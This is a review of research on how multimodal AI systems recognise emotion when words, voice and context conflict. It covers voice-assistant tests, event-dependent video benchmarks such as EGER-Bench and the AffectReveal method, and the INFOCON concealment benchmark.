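When the sound indicated that the caller needed protection, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the pipeline. In one call, 13 systems identified a customer's sarcasm in agreeing to buy a warranty, but all 13 started the sign-up. The four leading systems followed the words in 6% of calls in which they had identified an acute state, such as panic or gasping, and in 52% of calls in which they had identified a quieter one, such as resignation or confusion. Mangla chose these two groups after examining the results, so the contrast needs confirmation on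 new calls.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, found a similar pattern in three scenarios. In one, four live voice systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four ended the call in every run, though three could reliably identify the distress when asked. Telling them not to rely on the words alone changed the outcome in only one of 20 runs.

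### Is following the words a failure to understand?

A system can detect that a caller is upset and still respond wrongly because its instructions don't say how to handle such calls. On emotional calls, the four leading systems in VoxParity scored 0.33 higher than the pipeline when the instructions included a rule for these cases, but no higher when the rule was left out. Some of these errors may therefore reflect missing instructions more than a failure to recognize emotion.

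People did better without the rule. About 20 volunteers chose the routine action on 18% of the protective calls they answered. However, they had learned from the game's introduction that the voice determines the right move, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

The multiple-choice question may also overstate what a system detects when making a decision, because the options suggest what to listen for. When Mangla had Gemini 3.7 Flash describe the caller before acting, its descriptions were often too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for someone who was sobbing. On emotional calls where the prompt had no rule, adding an accurate description and a stated rule raised its score from 0.40 to 0.83.

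The finding that the leading systems' main problem is deciding, rather than recognizing cues, depends partly on which clips are in the test. A Gemini model screened most of the clips and kept those in which it detected the intended cue, which makes voice systems seem better at recognizing cues. After a correction for guessing, the leading systems recognized cues about as often as the volunteers did (0.77 compared with 0.79). But on 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, most of which the screening model had rejected, the systems scored 0.35 and the volunteers 0.75.

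### Does a conflict mean that someone is hiding an emotion?

Jonas's flat voice might lead Ines to suspect that he is hiding envy. In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a research proposal with no results, Wang and Zhou (2026) argue that a conflict between cues is not enough to show this, because it can also come from mixed feelings, personal style or context. Jonas might be pleased for Ines but sad that she will be moving away, he might always talk in a flat voice, or he might be exhausted after a night shift. People can also hide an emotion without visible conflict between cues.

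| | Words and voice agree | Words and voice conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas is hiding envy | He sounds delighted | His voice is flat |
| Jonas is hiding nothing | He sounds delighted | His voice is flat because he is tired |

When words and voice conflict, the probability that the speaker is hiding an emotion depends on how common concealment is. In an invented example, 10% of people who congratulate a friend are hiding envy, and 40% of them sound flat, compared with 15% of the others. A flat voice then raises the probability of hidden envy from 10% to 23% (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.135)). If Jonas had applied for the promotion his friend got, the starting probability might be 50%, and a flat voice would raise it to 73%. Knowing that he wanted the job too, a covert contextual cue, changes the estimate more than the conflict does.

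Wang and Zhou want to label a person's expressed emotion, internal emotion and concealment separately. They would take evidence of concealment from participants' own reports or from the design of the experiment, such as an instruction to hide what they feel. This would be a better basis for the label than conflict between cues alone. But their planned model would be trained to amplify the differences between one cue and the others, which could teach it to treat conflict as concealment. In their example, a person watches a horror film with a neutral face while feeling afraid. If that person says nothing, no words or voice contradict the face, and only the film suggests fear.

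### Who decides the correct answer?

When every cue agrees, it matters little which one the label is based on. When they conflict, this choice determines which answers are correct.

| Study | What makes an answer correct | Correct answer for Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | The emotion that the synthesizer was told to imitate | Neutral |
| Sun and colleagues | The combined label for the whole clip | The annotators' overall impression |
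| Mangla | The author's reading of a rule or professional practice | Whatever action the rule requires |

None of these labels records what Jonas felt. The label that Han and colleagues call the "true emotion" is the majority vote among labels for the sound, the picture and the whole clip. Language models drafted those labels and people checked them, so the result is a perceived emotion, as it is for texts whose literal and intended meanings differ.

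Following the voice is not always correct either. *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing* reports that tone of voice affects listeners more than the meaning of the words. But people's judgements become less consistent when the two conflict. In *Beyond semantics*, one group's ratings of joyful and sad poems varied much more when the reader's voice contradicted the poem. A single correct label is therefore hardest to justify for clips with conflicting cues, which are the clips these tests depend on.

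### Constructed and natural conflicts

Constructed clips can change the voice while keeping the words the same, but they may not sound like real speech. In a listening test by Corrêa and colleagues, people identified the intended emotion in 71% of natural recordings and in 39% to 62% of synthetic ones, depending on the synthesizer. A model that ignores an unconvincing sad voice might respond to a real one. VoxParity provides some evidence against this concern. Mangla recorded 49 versions of the calls himself, and on comparable calls Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about as much from his voice as from the synthetic one. However, he was the only speaker, and he knew what the study was testing.

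Constructed sets also overrepresent combinations that are rare in everyday speech. *Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* describes a listening test for which an actress recorded every pairing of five emotions in the words with five in the voice, including "I won the lottery" in a sad voice. Each pairing appears equally often, although people rarely sound sad when they say they have won the lottery.

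Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked for conflicts between words and voice in recordings that were not altered to create them. They averaged the words' emotional ratings from a dictionary, measured how far this average was from a speech model's rating of the voice, and converted the distance into an estimated probability that the two conflict. For each standard deviation increase in this probability, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-audio would make a mistake rose by 15% to 25%, depending on the dataset. An increase of one standard deviation would therefore raise a 40% error rate to between 43% and 45%, a much smaller effect than the near-total reliance on words in Corrêa and colleagues' synthetic clips.

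Natural conflicts may be milder, or the measure may miss them. Averaging word ratings ignores negation, so "I'm not happy" in a sad voice could count as a conflict. The effect on MELD also disappeared when a different program rated the voice. Human judgments are not much more reliable. Two raters agreed only moderately on whether the words and voice conflicted in 180 acted clips (Cohen's kappa of 0.46).

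## Videos in which the deciding event lies outside the frame

A short clip shows an athlete in tears. She looks sad, but she is happy because she has just won an Olympic final. In the photographs of birthday parties and funerals, the background gave at least some evidence of the situation. Nothing in this clip shows who won, so neither a person nor a model can find out by studying it more carefully.

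In *AffectReveal*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use an athlete like this to introduce a dataset and a method, both released in September 2026. The dataset, EGER-Bench, consists of videos and images in which the emotion depends on an event outside the frame. The method, also called AffectReveal, searches the web for that event and passes what it finds to an emotion-recognition model.

### Tears and winners' faces

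People tend to interpret tears as sadness when they have no other context. Ito, Ong and Kitada (2019), in *Emotional Tears Communicate Sadness but Not Excessive Emotions Without Other Contextual Knowledge*, digitally added tears to photographs of faces. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated neutral faces about 22 points sadder with tears than without. Angry, fearful and disgusted faces also looked sadder with tears. The experiment included no happy faces, so it doesn't show how people would judge a tearful, smiling winner.

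Intense emotion is hard to judge from the face even without tears. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Aviezer, Trope and Todorov used photographs of people at moments such as victory, defeat, grief and joy. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 15 people who judged only the faces did no better than chance. Two other groups of 15, one shown the body and the other the whole person, were far more accurate. In a later study of tennis players, *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, people correctly judged 63% of losing faces and 62% of winning ones, where guessing would give 50%. The face probably contains some information about the result, but not much.

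### Choosing and labelling the clips

Qian and colleagues looked for misleading reactions using phrases such as "tears of joy", "putting on a brave face" and "forcing a smile". They found news and interview videos on the web and took clips of less than 10 seconds from them, each centred on one person. For television series, including *Friends* and the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*, they searched the scripts and used subtitles to locate the scenes. This produced 10,052 clips averaging 6.1 seconds. One frame from each clip, plus 682 news photographs, made up a parallel set of 10,734 images.

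Annotators examined each news clip with its original webpage and headline, and each television clip with the surrounding dialogue and scene. They kept a clip only if it was insufficient or could mislead on its own. They then chose one of 11 emotions, based on the person's reaction and role in the whole event. The label is therefore a well-informed observer's judgement. It lacks the authority of the narrators' own reports in *CAREBench* because nobody asked the person in the clip what they felt.

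A caption such as "Olympic champion" would reveal the event, and a subtitle might name the emotion. Qian and colleagues therefore made a second version of every clip and image, using one program to detect visible text and another to paint over it. Models received no sound in either version. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the strongest model they tested, chose the right emotion in 35.56% of videos with the text visible and 25.00% with it painted over.

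Qian and colleagues assigned about 60% of the data to training, 10% to validation and 30% to testing, and kept each frame in the same split as its clip so that no model trains on a frame from a test video. But they don't report keeping whole episodes, actors or news events together, so a model could be trained on one scene with Ross from *Friends* and tested on another.

### What people could tell with and without the event

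Six annotators judged 480 randomly chosen items in two versions, one with only the visual input and one that added the event. They chose the correct emotion for 163 items (34%) without the event and 346 (72%) with it. Guessing among the 11 emotions would give an accuracy of about 9%.

No annotator saw the same item in both versions. Someone who had read about the gold medal could not forget it when judging the clip alone. Someone who judged the clip alone first might stick to that answer, or might take the extra text as a hint to change it. Using different people avoids both problems, but those who judged an item with the event described may have been better at the task. Differences in skill are unlikely to be the main explanation for a gap of 38 points.

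The size of the gap depends heavily on how Qian and colleagues chose the items. They had already discarded clips that annotators considered sufficient by themselves, so people were bound to do badly without knowing the event. Suppose 5% of everyday videos are like those in EGER-Bench and the event makes no difference to the rest. Knowing the event would then improve accuracy on everyday videos by about 2 points (0.05 × 38). If the share were 50%, the improvement would be 19 points. The human test doesn't measure the actual share.

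A test on MER2023, a conventional emotion dataset that wasn't designed to require knowledge of events outside the frame, suggests that the benefit is often small. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's accuracy rose from 78.63% with the picture alone to 81.51% with AffectReveal, but its average recall did not improve.

The people who judged the 480 items with the event text also had the same kind of information as the original labellers, which alone would increase agreement. The text itself may have named the emotion. A news page found by searching for "tears of joy" may well contain those words, in which case a reader can answer "happy" without thinking about what winning means to an athlete. Qian and colleagues removed emotion labels and direct descriptions of emotion from the event text in one of their tests on models, but they mention no such step for the human test.

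A third group who read about the event without seeing the clip would have shown how much the visible reaction contributed, which might be little. When Goel and colleagues repeated their experiment with a nationally representative sample, the situation alone best predicted judgements for 77% of participants, and the face alone for 4%. If the same is true of EGER-Bench, the version with the event is mostly a reading task.

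### How AffectReveal looks for the event

AffectReveal first has a model list clues that might identify the event, such as clothing, logos, objects, actions and the venue. It turns the best clues into queries, runs one web search and one image search, and summarizes the results as a provisional identification of the event.

The provisional event may involve the right person but be wrong in a way that reverses the emotion. AffectReveal therefore checks four details: which event it was, what role the person had in it, how the people are related, and how it ended. When the search results give a concrete reason to doubt one of these, the system writes an alternative that changes only that detail and searches for evidence for it. It tests up to three alternatives. A model then compares the provisional event with the alternatives that have some support and selects the most likely account.

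One clip shows the Chinese gymnast Xiao Ruoteng. The first search linked the clip to the individual final at the Tokyo Olympics, where he won silver, and the emotion model predicted "happy". After the checks, AffectReveal linked it to the team final in Paris, where his team missed the gold medal, and the model predicted "sad", which matches the label.

The next stage compares the event with the clip. If the system used the athlete's tears to confirm that she had lost, it would be relying on the very cue that might be misleading. So it masks every face and describes only what remains. It then breaks this description and the account of the event into up to four facts each and scores every pair 1 for strong support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. The overall score is

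(A + B) / 2

where A is the average, over the facts from the clip, of each fact's best score, and B is the same average over the facts about the event.

Suppose the facts extracted from a clip are "a gymnast stands beside a mat" and "his teammates hug him", and the facts about the event are "he competed in a team final" and "his team missed the gold". When compared with the fact about the final, the first clip fact might score 1 and the second 0.5, while neither supports the fact about the result. A is then 0.75, B is 0.5 and the overall score is 0.625. An incorrect account in which the team won gold would score at least as high, because hugging is just as compatible with winning. The check can detect an event in the wrong sport or venue, but it does little to verify the result, which is the detail missing from the frame.

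Finally, the emotion model receives the original clip with the face visible, along with the event, the facts from the clip and the score. AffectReveal doesn't change the emotion model itself.

### Nearly all the gain came from the first search

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model, on videos. "Fine-tuned" means that Qian and colleagues trained it further on EGER-Bench.

| | Text removed | Text visible |
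|---|---|---|
| Clip only | 17.94% | 22.52% |
| With AffectReveal | 29.80% | 33.29% |
| Fine-tuned, clip only | 25.45% | 32.72% |
| Fine-tuned, with AffectReveal | 36.08% | 36.78% |

On text-free videos, searching for the event helped more than training on thousands of labelled clips, and doing both helped most. A model can learn from training which emotions are common in EGER-Bench, or that smiles there are often forced, but it can't learn who won a particular final that way.

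The model was 28.74% accurate with only the event from the first search. The elaborate checks that followed added only 1.06 points, or about 32 of the 3,010 test videos. The improvement was 2.08 points on television clips, where relationships between characters matter more, and 0.29 on news and interviews.

An automatic comparison found that the recovered event also contradicted the annotators' source in 57.14% of text-free videos and fully matched it in only 13.95%. AffectReveal got the outcome right 15.03% of the time. On 500 videos with visible text, the automatic ratings agreed with those of human judges in 64.4% of cases, but they counted 46% of the events as full matches, compared with 37% for the human judges. Both figures are far above 13.95%, so captions and subtitles seem to make the event much easier to find.

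It is puzzling that events with so many errors help this much, because people who are told the wrong event tend to believe it. Kayyal, Widen and Russell (2015), in *Context is more powerful than we think*, showed 60 people the faces of 15 athletes who had just won or lost at the 2012 Olympics. Some observers were told the true result, some a false one and some nothing. Those who were told a result judged the faces according to it, whatever the face displayed.

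A mistaken account may often have the right tone, for example if it describes the wrong final but correctly reports a defeat. The retrieved text may also contain emotion words. AffectReveal's instructions forbid it to assign an emotion label, but a phrase like "tearful celebration" could still appear, turning the missing covert cue into an overt one. It is also possible that any text about an event makes this model use a wider range of answers. Giving the model the account retrieved for a different clip would test this. If accuracy still rose well above 17.94%, the content of the event could not be the whole explanation.

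### When the model receives the correct event

In one test, Qian and colleagues took the event description they had saved from each clip's source, removed the emotion words, and gave it to Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The table compares the model's average recall with that of the human annotators.

| Evidence | People | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Visual input only | 27.80% | 24.15% |
| With AffectReveal's event | not tested | 34.76% |
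| With the event from the source | 65.80% | 39.36% |

Qian and colleagues emphasize that AffectReveal achieved about 70% of the improvement that the source event produced. The comparison between the model and people seems more important. The model did nearly as well as people without the event, but people gained 38 points when the event was included, while the model gained 15.

Missing evidence therefore explains why the model does badly on the clips alone, but not why it still does badly when given a description of the event. Some of the remaining difference between the model and people may come from how the two were tested. The model's descriptions had no emotion words, while the annotators' may have had them, and the saved descriptions sometimes omit a role, relationship or outcome. People also judged 480 items from the whole benchmark, whereas the model's score covers only the test videos.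 Repeating the human test with the same text the model received would show how much of the 26-point difference is due to reasoning.

Even people who knew the deciding event disagreed with the label 28% of the time. A winner who cries could be happy, proud or surprised, but EGER-Bench lists these as separate options and counts only one as correct.

### INFOCON: labels from the whole film, tests on a few seconds

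*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced INFOCON, a benchmark whose labels again depend on evidence that models don't receive. It has 29,480 clips of at most 12 seconds from films and from games of Werewolf, in which players conceal their roles. The labels describe what speakers do with information rather than what they feel. A speaker may disclose everything, withhold part of it, let something slip, make something up, evade a question or hit back at an accusation.

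In a clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that will interest him. The label is "selective withholding", because she knows what the item is and why it matters but doesn't say. Only a viewer who has followed the story can work this out, because the clip itself, which lasts under 11 seconds, doesn't show that she is leaving anything out.

GPT-based agents assigned the labels using the complete source video and independent evidence such as a screenplay or the players' secret roles. Two graduate students relabelled 100 clips using the same material and matched the labels 86% of the time, which is good evidence that the labels follow from the full story. But nobody measured how well people do with the clip alone, so there is no equivalent of the 33.96% from EGER-Bench, and we can't tell how far a model's score falls short of what is possible.

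The best model not trained on INFOCON had a macro-F1 of 23.9%. After training, Qwen3-Omni reached 39.3%, with an accuracy of 52.7%. Training made it much more likely to answer "full disclosure". It found 91% of those cases, up from 13%, but only 16% of withholding cases, down from 47%. This may be sensible given the missing evidence, because if a truthful remark sounds the same whether or not the speaker is holding something back, a model will be right more often by choosing the more common label.

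Whether a clip comes from a film or a game is also a shortcut to its label. Full disclosure accounts for 59% of the film clips and 10% of the game clips, while evasion accounts for 4% and 42%. A program that answered "full disclosure" for every film and "evasion" for every game would be about 49% accurate on the test set, assuming the labels there are split between films and games as they are overall. Its macro-F1 would be only about 21%, so the trained model must have learned more than this shortcut.

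The evidence is weaker on INFOCON's easier task, which groups the six labels into behaviour that is consistent or inconsistent with truthful communication. Qwen3-Omni was 73.0% accurate after training, but a model could score about 74% just by recognizing whether each clip came from a film or a game. Bian and colleagues kept each film and each game entirely in either the training set or the test set, but this can't remove general differences between films and games.

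### Can a model be at fault for evidence it never received?

Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence can support a label even when the clip alone does not determine it. In that case, a wrong answer is no evidence about the model's reasoning. Suppose a dataset contains 100 indistinguishable clips of crying athletes, 60 labelled happy and 40 labelled sad. No model can do better than 60% from the clips alone, however well it understands sport or people.

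Older datasets have the same mismatch, though it is usually smaller. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that IEMOCAP's annotators rated the turns of a conversation in order, while many models receive one turn at a time.

A model can still be at fault for giving a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered questions about text and images so that the evidence no longer supported an answer. Under ordinary instructions, the three vision-language models they tested rarely declined to answer. The models tended to decline when the image or text was missing, but they tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. A clip of a crying athlete is closer to the second case because the picture is clear and seems to support an answer.

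EGER-Bench requires a model to choose one of 11 emotions, and INFOCON requires one of six strategies, so neither tests whether a model would recognize that it can't tell. A fairer test would add a "can't tell" option and present each clip twice, first alone and then with information about the deciding event. For the athlete, "can't tell" would be a good answer to the clip alone, and "happy" would be the correct answer once the model has the result. If a model answered "sad" both times, missing evidence could explain only the first mistake.

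Giving a model the event is fair only if the event isn't the label. In *iMiGUE-3K* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,484 interviews with tennis players, the label is the match result, as it was in the competition on hidden emotion. The researchers compared only methods that don't use the transcript, because the words could reveal the result. Their best system was about 64% accurate on 93 test interviews, compared with 56% for always answering "won". A model given the result would have nothing left to infer in this dataset, whereas in EGER-Bench it would still have to infer how the athlete feels about winning.
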